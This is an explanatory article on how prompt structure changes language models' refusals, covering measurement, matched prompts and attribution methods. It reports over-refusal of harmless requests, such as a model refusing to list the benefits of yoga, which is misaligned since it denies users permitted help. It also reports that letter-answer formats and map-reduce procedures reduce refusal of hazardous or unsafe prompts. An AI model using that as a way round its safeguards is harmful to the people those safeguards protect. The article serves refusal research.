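# Explaining How Prompt Structure Changes a Language Model's Refusals: Attribution, Probing, Validation and the Limits of Output-Only Access

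## Refusal, prompt structure and hidden states

A refusal is a response in which a language model declines all or part of a request. Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could lead to harm, but this training also makes them refuse harmless requests, often because these resemble harmful ones. Researchers call this over-refusal. A standard example is a question about how to "kill" a process, which in computing means to stop a program that hangs. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses the prompt "How to kill a python process", which contains an alarming verb and could be misread as a question about killing a snake. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) report that Llama 3, a chat model from Meta, declined to explain the easiest way to "sever" one's employment with a company, a request with no violent verb.

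Whether a model refuses depends on more than the content of the request. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) put the same 250 safe questions to Llama 2 with and without Meta's original system prompt, a block of text placed before the conversation that tells the model how to behave. The model fully refused 38% of the questions with the system prompt and 14% without it. Partial refusals, which mix declining and answering, were 21.6% with it and 15.6% without it. The two runs differed in prompt structure, which means everything about a prompt except the content of the request: roles, markers, order, grammatical form, surrounding turns and instructions about the answer's format.

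Suppose a model is given the question "How do I kill a process that won't stop?" in two formats. In the first, the question follows a system prompt about safety, and the model replies that it can't help with killing. In the second, there is no system prompt, the question comes with four lettered options and an instruction to reply with a single letter, and the model picks the right option. The two prompts differ in at least four ways: the system text, the options, the letter instruction and the length. An explanation of the change in the answer should identify which of these differences caused it, and through what computation inside the model.

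### How a chat model reads a prompt

A chat model receives a conversation as a sequence of tokens. To produce this sequence, software first wraps the system, user and assistant text in a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where each turn starts and ends and whose turn it is. It then splits the result into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or markers. The table below follows the Llama 3 template, with an invented system prompt and the markers described in words.

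| Order | What the model reads | Name |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker for the start of the text, then a header with the role "system" | Template tokens |
| 2 | "You are a careful assistant.", then an end-of-turn marker | System text, closed by a template token |
| 3 | A header with the role "user" | Template tokens |
| 4 | "How do I kill a process that won't stop?" | The request; its final token is the last request token |
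| 5 | An end-of-turn marker, a header with the role "assistant", line breaks | Post-instruction tokens |

The post-instruction tokens come between the request and the answer. They contain no user content, but later evidence indicates that they play a large part in refusal. Their number varies by model. Llama 2 has only a short closing marker, while Qwen3 also has an empty reasoning block when the user turns reasoning off. The position of the last request token can also be ambiguous. In a multiple-choice prompt, the user's turn usually continues after the question with the options and a cue such as "Answer:", so the question ends before the turn does.

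The model turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Write $h_i^{(l)}$ for the hidden state of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$. Leaving out details such as normalisation, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, give the update in two steps:

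$$\tilde{h}_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{h}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{h}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

The attention block (Attn) adds to the state of token $i$ a weighted mixture of information from the states of that token and all tokens before it. It has several attention heads that work in parallel, each with its own weights. The feed-forward block (MLP) then transforms the state of each token separately. Both blocks add to the state rather than replace it, so information from an early layer can persist to the last layer.

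Under these equations, only attention lets one part of a prompt affect the computation at another, so if a system prompt changes the answer to a later question, it does so through attention. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so two prompts that are identical up to some token also have identical hidden states up to that token. A letter instruction placed after the question therefore cannot change the hidden states of the question's tokens, only how those states affect later tokens.

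After the last layer $L$, the model converts the state of the final token into one score per entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Unembed}(h_n^{(L+1)})\big)$$

Here $n$ is the last post-instruction token. The model picks or samples a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Refusals tend to open in the same few ways, so this first distribution helps predict whether the model will refuse. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, sampled answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to open-ended questions about hazardous topics. "I" was the first token in 99.5% of the refusals and in 1.7% of the other answers. Predicting refusal from the first token fails for a model that writes out its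 reasoning before it answers, because that token begins the reasoning.

### The features that can vary

| Structural feature | Versions for the running example |
|---|---|
| System or user placement | An instruction in the system turn, or the same words in the user's turn |
| Template markers | The model's own template, or the question without some of its markers |
| Answer-format instruction | None, or a demand for a single letter |
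| Grammatical form | "How do I kill a process that won't stop?", "Tell me how to kill a process that won't stop.", "I need to kill a process that won't stop." |
| Order | An instruction before the question, or after it |
| Added text and length | The question alone, or after a sentence about who is asking |
| Earlier turns | The question as the opening message, or after another exchange |

The evidence for these features is uneven. System prompts clearly affect refusal. Besides the Llama 2 result, Röttger and colleagues found that a guardrail prompt raised full refusals of safe questions by Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, from 0.8% to 9.6%. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) also reports large swings in both directions from changes to the system prompt alone. But these comparisons change the system prompt's content rather than moving a fixed text from one role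 to another. Epifantsev and colleagues put the same answer-format instruction in either the system turn or the user's turn of a multiple-choice prompt. They found no statistically significant difference between the two placements, although adding the instruction in either place cut refusal sharply. Some models have no separate system role to test. *COSMIC* (2025) notes that this was true of the Gemma models it used, so the system text went in front of the user's instruction.

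Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of answer format on harmless tasks in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They asked 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) to classify texts, using three wordings and three degrees of strictness about the form of the answer. The models refused open-ended prompts more often. The researchers also tested added text by putting a sentence that assigned the model a persona before the task. This raised Qwen1.5-32B's refusal rate from zero to 17.27% when it rated how offensive a text was. The newer models were mostly less sensitive.

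A longer prompt differs from a short one in meaning as well as length, so separating their effects requires a further control. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More (2026)* tested prefixes in which the asker claims a legal role, then rewrote them with matched length and style. Llama refused 11 and 12 times out of 200 for the two versions of the lawyer prefix, and 15 and 16 times for the two versions of a supreme-court prefix, all far above the rate without a prefix. Other models' refusals varied more with the wording, but the direction of the effect was the same. These results suggest that the claimed role is the cause, at least for the one category of requests that the check covered.

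The effect of instruction order on refusal varies by model. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), a study of models that take images and text, moved an instruction from before the question to after it. Refusal fell by 7.6 and 8.1 points in two InternVL models and rose by 14.9 points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These net figures understate how many outcomes changed, because shifts toward and away from refusal offset each other. Across models, moving an instruction switched the outcome between answering and refusing for 13.7% to 23.6% of the items.

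Earlier turns in a conversation can affect whether a model refuses, even when they are harmless. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked nine production models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a negative verdict on some class of institutions, which they often decline to give. After answering a neutral factual question on the same topic, all nine complied with the identical request less often, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. All 60 requests followed one pattern, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a question about computer processes.

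Grammatical form is the least explored feature on the list. XSTest can't be used to study it because all its prompts are questions. *SWAY* (2026) found that clause type changes how far models give in to a user's stated view, with imperatives producing the largest effects and interrogatives staying near zero for one Llama model. This result concerns sycophancy, so it only makes an effect on refusal plausible. Changing a prompt's form can also change the request. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) observes that "translate this to English" can be shortened to "to English" without loss, whereas "how do you say this in French" stops being a question when shortened to "in French".

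### Where refusal comes from

A base model continues whatever text it gets. Developers add refusal afterwards, by training the model further on example answers and on preferences between answers. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful output in 68.6% of cases and the trained version in none. When the base model's answer was forced to begin with a refusal phrase, its rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, so the base model could already continue a refusal once one had begun. The two versions also differed most in their probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer, which suggests that safety training had mainly taught the model when to start refusing. That would help to explain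 why prompt structure matters so much, because a small shift in the probabilities at one position can change the rest of the answer.

Models trained differently also differ in how often they refuse. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open-weight models and found over-refusal rates from 0.26% to 40.70% on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look risky. Models were more similar within families than between them, which they attribute to each family's post-training, but with so few generations per family the difference in over-refusal was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found much less stability on their tasks. Refusals to rate offensiveness fell from 87.36% in Llama2-13B to 0.10% in Llama3.2-3B, while Gemma's rose from 0.19% in the first-generation 7B model to 13.18% in the next generation's 9B model.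 An explanation that holds for one model version therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

A message that declines a request may not come from the chat model. Many services screen inputs with a separate guard model, which can stop a prompt before the chat model processes it. The chat model's hidden states cannot explain such a block, and someone who sees only the output may be unable to distinguish it from the chat model's own refusal. Jordan logged blocks by the providers' classifiers separately from refusals.

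### Three kinds of claim

"The letter instruction made the model answer" can mean several things, and they need different evidence.

A behavioural claim states that a structural feature of the prompt changes a model's refusals. The Llama 2 comparison supports such a claim, because the model refuses less when the system prompt is removed and the questions stay the same. Since the experimenters made this change themselves, the result is evidence that it caused the drop in refusals, but it doesn't show what happened inside the model.

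The claim that a hidden state predicts refusal is correlational. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes hidden states as input, to tell whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer. The probe beat a classifier based on the words of the prompt by 7.4 percentage points, and by 9.6 points on questions about events after the model's training data ended, where all the refusals occurred. The paper points out that the late hidden states must encode refusal in some way, since they produce the answer, so a probe's success there is unsurprising. A probe can also pick up many things, and its success does not show which of them the model uses. Prompts in different formats have different hidden states for reasons unrelated to refusal, and a probe may learn the format instead.

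From here on, a causal claim means a claim that a particular component inside the model produces the change. Researchers can test such a claim by changing that component and observing the output. Arditi and colleagues computed the average difference between a model's hidden states on harmful and on harmless instructions. This difference is a direction in the space of hidden states, and they added it to the states at one layer while the model read harmless instructions. Across 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters, this made the models refuse requests they normally answer. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. So such a direction can clearly cause refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that there is more than one such direction, and finds that the directions mainly track the reason a model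 gives for refusing.

Even if a direction can cause refusal, a given change of format may not work through it. To show that it does, an analyst has to intervene on the differently structured prompts themselves. Epifantsev and colleagues intervened on multiple-choice questions by disabling the attention heads that contribute most to the answer letter. This restored some of the probability of refusing in Llama-3.1-8B but not in Qwen3-8B.

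| Claim | What the analyst must be able to do | Access |
|---|---|---|
| A structural feature changes refusal | Send prompts and read the answers; token probabilities help | Output-only |
| A hidden state predicts refusal | Record hidden states while the model runs | Internal, read only |
| A component produces the change | Record hidden states and overwrite them, or disable parts of the model, during a run | Internal, read and write |

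In practice, outside researchers have internal access only to open-weight models. Zhao and colleagues worked with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and warn that their findings may not hold for larger ones. Jordan could use the production models in his experiment, including Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, only through their public interfaces, so his results on them cover only their behaviour.

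## Setting up the comparison and measuring refusal

To show that a structural feature changes refusal, an analyst needs two prompts that differ only in that feature and a way of counting refusals that is equally accurate for both. Otherwise, the analyst may find a difference that the feature did not cause.

### Matched prompts

Matched prompts make the same request and differ in one structural feature. The two formats of the process question described earlier are not matched, because they differ in several features at once. The analyst can instead move from one to the other in steps:

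| Prompt | Safety text in the system turn | Lettered options | Letter instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | No | Yes | Yes |

Each prompt differs from the one above it in a single feature, so a change in refusal between prompts 3 and 4 suggests that the letter instruction caused it. Length also changes from step to step, but the analyst can control for this by replacing the instruction with a neutral sentence of the same length.

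Prompts meant to differ only in format often differ in wording too. Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options, so researchers reword them for the open-ended format. Epifantsev and colleagues did this with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, changing "Which of the following genes" to "What genes", for example. They reworded 830 of the 3,668 questions, including 43% of those on chemistry, 31% on biology and 13% on cybersecurity. For these questions, a difference in refusal could come from the missing options or from the new wording. Because the share of reworded questions varies so much by subject, rewording could also affect comparisons between subjects.

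Leaving the wording unchanged can be just as misleading. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models 220 items in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. The models did better with options on the 50 items from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but three of those items still referred to options in the open-ended version, which had none. Excluding these three reduced the advantage of multiple choice from 8.8 to 6.0 percentage points. The simplest remedy is to use the reworded question in both formats, so that "What command stops a process?" appears once with options and once without. An analyst can also check whether the result holds among the questions that needed no rewording.

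The two formats in Epifantsev and colleagues' main comparison also differed in two other ways. The system prompt for multiple choice described an exam assistant that outputs only a letter, while the open-ended one asked for an accurate answer. They also counted refusals by the most likely next token in one format and by phrases in sampled answers in the other. Their follow-up experiment is better controlled because it kept the question and options fixed and used one measure throughout, the probability that the answer opens with "I". On 154 questions that Llama-3.1-8B had mostly refused in open-ended form, this probability fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05 when they added a role sentence and an instruction to answer with a letter. With the role sentence alone, it stayed between 0.34 and 0.52.

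The researchers repeated this with three wordings of the instructions and found a similar drop each time. Several wordings are needed to tell whether the demand for a letter matters or only the particular phrase. Paraphrasing the request also helps, as long as the suspected trigger stays in. "How do I kill a hung process?" is a fair variant of the running example, but "How do I stop a hung process?" removes the verb that the model may be reacting to.

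### Crossing two features

Changing one feature at a time can miss effects that depend on a second feature. A 2×2 design tests all four combinations of two features. Suppose that a model refuses a set of harmless questions at these invented rates:

| | Open-ended | Options and letter instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No safety prompt | 10% | 2% |
| Safety prompt | 40% | 4% |

The safety prompt adds 30 points in the open-ended format but only 2 in the letter format. The 28-point difference between these effects is the interaction. An analyst who had tested the safety prompt only on multiple-choice questions would have concluded that it hardly matters. Some of the interaction could arise because rates near zero leave little room for change, so it helps to compare the odds too (the refusal rate divided by the rate of other answers). The safety prompt multiplies the odds by 6 in the open-ended format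 and by about 2 in the letter format, so the interaction remains.

Gringras used a design of this kind, crossing the answer format with a procedure in which three model calls each answer the whole question and a fourth merges their answers. Each of the four combinations had 1,100 answers. In multiple choice, 772 were safe or correct both with and without the procedure. In the open-ended format, 837 were safe or correct with the procedure and 843 without it. Changing the format therefore made a difference of about 6 percentage points, while the procedure made almost none in either format.

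The follow-up by Epifantsev and colleagues did not use a full factorial design. The letter instruction never appeared without the role sentence, so we cannot tell whether it would have the same effect alone. The options were always present, so their contribution is also unknown.

### What counts as a refusal

Suppose the model replies to the running example: "I can't help with killing, but if you mean a computer program, end it in the task manager." The reply opens with a refusal but still gives the user an answer. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) would count it as a partial refusal, a category it also uses for irrelevant answers and other replies that are hard to classify. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) instead sorts replies into comply, refuse and ambiguous. It counts a deflection without substance as a refusal, and a request for clarification as ambiguous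 when the prompt is harmless but incomplete.

These rules can change the result a lot. Yuan and colleagues built XSB, a set of 580 single-turn prompts, of which 340 are safe. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fully refused 1.2% of the safe prompts and partially refused 2.7%, while Llama-3.3 fully refused 2.0% and partially refused 3.4%. Counting partial refusals therefore roughly triples the refusal rate. If a new format turned full refusals into partial ones, an analyst who counted only full refusals would report a large drop, while one who counted both would report no change. Reporting the categories separately avoids this, as does writing down the rules before looking at the answers.

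### Five ways to measure it

| Measure | What it records | Access | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Share of sampled answers that refuse | Text | Slow, so samples are small |
| Model judge | The same, labelled by another language model | Text | Errors may differ between formats |
| Phrase matching | Share of answers with a listed phrase, such as "I cannot" | Text | Misses refusals in other words |
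| First-token proxy | Probability that the answer opens with a typical refusal token | Token probabilities | Other answers can open the same way |
| Log-probability of an opening | How likely a phrase such as "I can't" is as the opening | Token probabilities | Misses other openings |

The most direct refusal score is the share of refusals among several sampled answers to the same prompt. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* used eight answers per prompt, and Epifantsev and colleagues used eight or ten. Samples this small can miss rare refusals. If a model refuses a prompt 10% of the time, ten samples will contain no refusals in about 35% of cases ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). A single answer at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token, is even less informative because it doesn't show how close the model was to answering differently.

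Model judges agree fairly well with people. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two authors labelled 100 replies independently, and a model judge matched their agreed label for 95 of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.86. Jordan chose harder cases and hid the model's name and the judges' verdicts from the human annotator. His two model judges agreed with each other on 89 replies and matched the annotator on 81 of those. In seven of the eight mismatches, the judges labelled the reply a refusal and the annotator labelled it compliance.

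A judge that makes one type of error more often in one format can distort the comparison. Suppose a model truly refuses 20% of prompts in both formats, and the judge catches 95% of refusals in both. It wrongly flags 2% of the other answers in format A and 10% in format B, perhaps because format B produces more disclaimers. The measured refusal rates are then 20.6% and 27.0%, a gap of more than 6 points even though the true rates are equal. An overall agreement figure would not show this, so the analyst should have people label a sample from each format.

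**Phrase matching.** Gringras's data contain a real case of such bias. A keyword scorer and a model judge agreed poorly on 11,622 responses to XSTest and OR-Bench prompts (kappa 0.35). For one effect on DeepSeek V3.2, the keyword scorer gave −14.2 points and the judge gave +3.6. Keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras attributes this to long reasoning text, which such scorers mistake for partial compliance, so the errors depended on the prompt structure under test. The judge's labels are also open to doubt. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with it closely (kappa 0.86), but kappa was 0.49 when GPT-5.2 rescored about 50 of the refusal responses, in a sample weighted towards longer ones.

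*Measuring What Matters* (2025) suggests training a classifier on the application's own refusal style where general tools do badly. If the classifier is used to compare formats, its training data would have to include replies from every format.

**The first token.** Reading a probability at the start of the answer is much cheaper than sampling and judging whole answers, and it can register changes too small to show up in a few samples. Epifantsev and colleagues checked their proxy on open-ended WMDP answers. The shares given earlier for Llama-3.1-8B, where "I" opened 99.5% of refusals and 1.7% of other answers, come from 3,713 refusals and 32,967 other answers. That makes about 3,694 refusals and 560 other answers with this opening, so about 13% of the answers that opened with "I" were not refusals:

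$$\frac{0.017 \times 32{,}967}{0.017 \times 32{,}967 + 0.995 \times 3{,}713} \approx 0.13$$

This share grows as refusals become rarer. Qwen3-8B refused in only 375 of 29,344 answers. The proxy tokens, "I" and "As", began 94.4% of these refusals and 0.8% of the other answers, yet by the same calculation about 40% of the answers that began with them were not refusals. A proxy that works well for one model or format may therefore work poorly for another with fewer refusals.

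The check is also partly circular. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and "I can't", which start with "I". A refusal that contained none of the listed phrases would have counted as an ordinary answer, whether it opened with "Unfortunately" or with "I". Both the 99.5% and the 13% could change if people labeled the responses instead.

**The log-probability of an opening.** A longer opening is more specific than a single token. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the answer starts with the phrase, added up over its variants $v$:

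$$S(x) = \log \sum_{v} \prod_{t} p(v_t \mid x, v_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $v_t$ is the $t$-th token of the variant and $v_{<t}$ are the tokens before it. For Llama-3.2-3B, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) used two variants of "I can't" that differ only in the form of the apostrophe. The phrase covered about 88% of the refusals among its 11,000 labelled answers.

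On a balanced sample, the score had an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.764. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. At 0.764, the score puts about a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order, which is too many to judge single prompts reliably.

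Habibi and colleagues also found very low log-probabilities even for refused prompts. In one experiment, the best cut-off for the values their regression predicted was −27.95, a probability of less than one in a trillion. Values this low are hard to reconcile with a phrase that covers most refusals, since the model should assign such a phrase a high probability whenever it is about to refuse. An analyst who gets them should check that the score starts after the whole chat template, where the answer begins. For work on prompt structure, a more relevant test than AUROC is whether the share of sampled refusals rises when the score for the same request rises between two formats.

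### Formats that leave no room for a refusal

Some prompt formats make the probability of "I" as the first token meaningless as a proxy for refusal. If a prompt requires a single-letter answer, the model can refuse only by breaking the instruction, and a low probability of "I" may only mean that the answer letters have become more likely. If a prompt asks for JSON, the first token will usually be a bracket and any refusal will come inside the structure, so the proxy would be near zero whether or not the model refuses. A prompt that asks for a first-person story makes "I" more likely even when the model doesn't refuse.

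One solution is to make refusal possible in every format, for example with an option "E. I decline to answer" or a JSON field for declining. This changes the prompt, so the open-ended version needs an equivalent sentence that permits declining. Another solution is to let the model keep writing after the letter and judge the whole reply. If neither is possible, the experiment shows only that the model gave a letter, not that its tendency to refuse has disappeared. When the prompt instructs the model to answer with a letter, determining whether that tendency has disappeared takes evidence from inside the model.

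### How large are the effects?

Gringras reports that switching the same items from multiple-choice to open-ended raised safety scores by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on resistance to sycophancy. None of these tests measures refusal. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judge scored the open-ended ones, so the gaps combine the effects of format and scoring. They also vary by model. On sycophancy, the gap was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus 4.6, enough to change which of the two scored higher.

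The same study does measure refusal under another structural change, with a single judge scoring both conditions. In a map-reduce procedure, software has the model split a prompt into sub-questions and answer them in separate calls, then combines the results. Over-refusal was 13.7 points lower than with direct prompts, and GPT-5.2's rate fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer unsafe prompts, 83.2% instead of 94.4%. Map-reduce adds its own internal instructions, so the results reflect the whole procedure, not just the splitting.

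Longer conversations are harder to compare. Yuan and colleagues built MS-XSB, which has 30 scenarios, such as a magical world or a translation exercise, with 20 prompts each. They gave the model the scenario with the first prompt, then included up to four of its latest replies as context. DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all 20, which implies about 51% for turns 6 to 20. Over the same spans, the rate for Qwen2-VL, a model for images and text, fell from just under 40% to 27%.

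Yuan and colleagues attribute the decline to replies that drift away from the scenario and then mislead the model when they become part of its context. The design allows other explanations. The scenario text is no longer in the prompt after the first turn, and if the prompts always come in the same order, the later ones may be harder. Shuffling the order and repeating the scenario at every turn would separate these causes.

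Without context, full compliance was generally lower and more variable. For DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.3 and Qwen2-VL, full refusals stayed similar or fell slightly, so where their compliance dropped, partial refusals must have increased. DeepSeek-Coder's full refusals rose sharply, by more than 40 points in some cases. But the prompts are not matched, because removing the context may change what the user is asking for. Translating a threatening sentence for a language course, for example, is a different request from acting on it. Most MS-XSB requests are safe inside their scenario and often unsafe outside it, so a refusal without the context may be correct. The process question would be a cleaner test because it is harmless with or without an earlier conversation.

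### Analysing the pairs

Suppose an analyst puts 100 harmless requests to a model twice, once as plain questions and once with "Answer in one sentence" added. A refusal fits into one sentence, so both formats allow it. The invented results are:

| | Refused with the instruction | Answered with the instruction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused as plain question | 18 | 22 | 40 |
| Answered as plain question | 8 | 52 | 60 |
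| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Refusal falls from 40% to 26%, a net change of −14 points. But the outcome changed for 30 requests: 22 moved from refusal to answer and 8 moved the other way. An explanation that covers only the drop would leave the 8 new refusals unexplained. With $b = 8$ new refusals, $c = 22$ lost ones and $n = 100$ requests, the difference and its standard error are

$$d = \frac{b-c}{n} = -0.14, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} \approx 0.053$$

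An approximate 95% interval is $d \pm 1.96 \times SE$, or −24.4 to −3.6 points. Treating the two runs as unrelated samples would give a wider interval, −26.9 to −1.1, because it ignores that the model tends to refuse the same requests in both formats. McNemar's test uses only the 30 requests whose outcome changed. If each were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 1.6% of the time.

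When Gringras compared direct prompts with map-reduce on factual questions about AI, 30.9% of the items changed between correct and incorrect, but the net difference in accuracy was only −0.8 points. Some changes like these are random, and the analyst can estimate how many by running the plain questions twice. Suppose adding an instruction changes 30 of 100 outcomes. If 12 outcomes also differ between two identical runs, the analyst can't attribute all 30 changes to the instruction.

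More samples or paraphrases per request do not increase the number of independent requests. Ten samples for each of 100 requests give 1,000 answers in each format, but the analyst should first compute the difference in refusal share for each request and treat the 100 differences as the data. For complicated designs, a bootstrap can also treat each request as the independent unit. It draws whole requests at random with replacement, keeps all their answers together, recalculates the effect and repeats this many times. Gringras used this method because every item appeared under several conditions.

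A non-significant difference is not enough to rule a feature out. Gringras set a margin of 2 points in advance and treated two conditions as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference stayed within ±2 points. ReAct, a procedure that lets the model use simple tools before it answers, met this standard. It changed measured safety by −0.8 points, with an interval from −1.2 to −0.3, so the effect was statistically significant but too small to matter by that standard. The format gap on factual questions about AI was about as small, at −1.0 points, but it was measured on only ten items and its 95% interval ran from −16 to +15, so the true effect could be zero or large in either direction.

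## Attributing a refusal to parts of the prompt

A matched comparison shows whether a structural feature changes refusal. When two prompts differ in several features, or one question contains several words that might trigger a refusal, the analyst also needs to know how much each part contributed. Attribution divides a change in the refusal score among the parts of the prompt. In the running example, it might assign most of a refusal to the word "kill", most to a safety reminder in the system prompt, or some to each.

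### The score and the parts

Let $v(P)$ be the refusal score of a prompt $P$. Methods that only compare prompts can use the share of refusals among sampled answers. Gradient-based methods need a score that changes smoothly with the model's input, such as the log-probability that the answer opens with "I can't". This score also takes little compute. Habibi and colleagues appended the opening to the formatted prompt and read its three token probabilities from a single run of the model.

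The parts can be tokens, phrases or structural segments, such as a system prompt, an earlier turn or an instruction about the answer's format. Tokens are useful for finding trigger words, but segments are better for structural questions because an instruction like "Answer with a single letter" works as a whole. Deleting only "single" barely changes the instruction's meaning, so the word seems not to matter. The same may be true of most of the other words, even if the full instruction changes the answer. Using segments also keeps the number of combinations manageable, since four segments can be present or absent in 16 ways, while 40 tokens can be in about a trillion.

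The analyst has to decide where one segment ends and the next begins. *Learning from Prompt itself* (2026) splits prompts at section headers, list items and linking words, then has a language model merge fragments that are too short and split clauses that are too long. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, which studies how tool-using models choose their next action. They count something as a part only if they can remove it and leave the task intact. By this rule, the lettered options of a multiple-choice question are not a separate part if the prompt still demands a letter.

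Another approach is to score each token and add up the scores within each segment, which only works if the scores keep their signs. For one token-level method, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative scores to zero before adding. Applied to refusal, this would discard the effect of every word that makes the model more willing to answer, such as "process" in the running example.

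### Removing one part at a time

The simplest attribution compares the full prompt with a version that lacks part $i$:

$$a_i = v(P) - v(P \setminus i)$$

A positive score means that the part raises refusal. For $n$ parts this takes $n+1$ prompts, and text output is enough.

The method fails when parts of the prompt are redundant. Suppose the system prompt and the user's turn both contain a safety reminder, and either is enough to make the model refuse. The model still refuses when only one is deleted, so each reminder gets a score of zero even though together they cause the refusal.

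One part can also hide the effect of another. In a baggage task from Liao and colleagues, the user authorises two bags and an outdated preference says four. Qwen3-4B chose two. Without the authorisation it chose four, and without either statement it chose two again. The outdated preference therefore changed the choice once the authorisation was gone, but deleting it from the full prompt would probably have made no difference. In 12,120 comparisons across four models, the researchers removed one valid piece of evidence and tested whether the remaining unauthorised information changed the model's choice. It did in 24.6% of comparisons. The full pattern of the baggage task, in which a correct choice turns wrong and then correct again, occurred in only 2.4%. The researchers built the prompts to contain conflicts, so these figures don't show how often either result occurs in ordinary use.

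### Averaging over combinations

Suppose an analyst adds two things to the process question: a clarifying context ("A program on my laptop has frozen") and a safety reminder. The invented refusal probabilities are:

| Clarifying context | Safety reminder | Refusal probability |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.60 |
| Yes | No | 0.20 |
| No | Yes | 0.80 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.50 |

Adding both the context and the reminder lowers the probability of refusal from 0.60 to 0.50, a change of −0.10. The context's effect depends on whether the analyst adds it first or second. If the context comes first, it lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.20, a change of −0.40. If the reminder is already there, the context lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.50, a change of −0.30. The Shapley value is the average over the possible orders, here −0.35. The reminder adds 0.20 when it comes first and 0.30 when it comes second,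 so its Shapley value is +0.25. The two values sum to the total change of −0.10.

For a set $F$ of $n$ parts, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the general formula:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the effect of adding part $i$ to a prompt that already contains the parts in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide a score that meets three conditions: the contributions account for the full score, an absent part gets zero, and a part's value does not fall if the model changes so that the part's effect grows or stays the same in every combination.

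Removing parts one at a time from the full prompt gives different scores. Without the context, refusal rises from 0.50 to 0.80, so the context scores −0.30. Without the reminder, refusal falls from 0.50 to 0.20, so the reminder scores +0.30. The two scores sum to zero, even though adding both parts lowered refusal by 0.10.

The discrepancy comes from the interaction between the two parts:

$$I = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{context}) - v(\text{reminder}) + v(\text{neither}) = 0.50 - 0.20 - 0.80 + 0.60 = +0.10$$

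With both parts present, the probability of refusal is 0.10 higher than their separate effects would predict. The reminder weakens the reassurance that the context provides. The total change consists of −0.40 for the context, +0.20 for the reminder and +0.10 for the interaction. Removing each part in turn from the full prompt counts the interaction twice, while Shapley values give half of it to each part. That equal split is a convention, because the four probabilities don't determine which part the interaction belongs to. An analyst should therefore report the interaction separately. It is also present on the odds scale, where the context divides the odds of refusal by 6 without the reminder and by 4 with it.

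A regression can estimate the same quantities. Let $z_c$ and $z_r$ be 1 if the context and the reminder are present and 0 otherwise. The four probabilities then fit exactly:

$$v = 0.60 - 0.40\,z_c + 0.20\,z_r + 0.10\,z_c z_r$$

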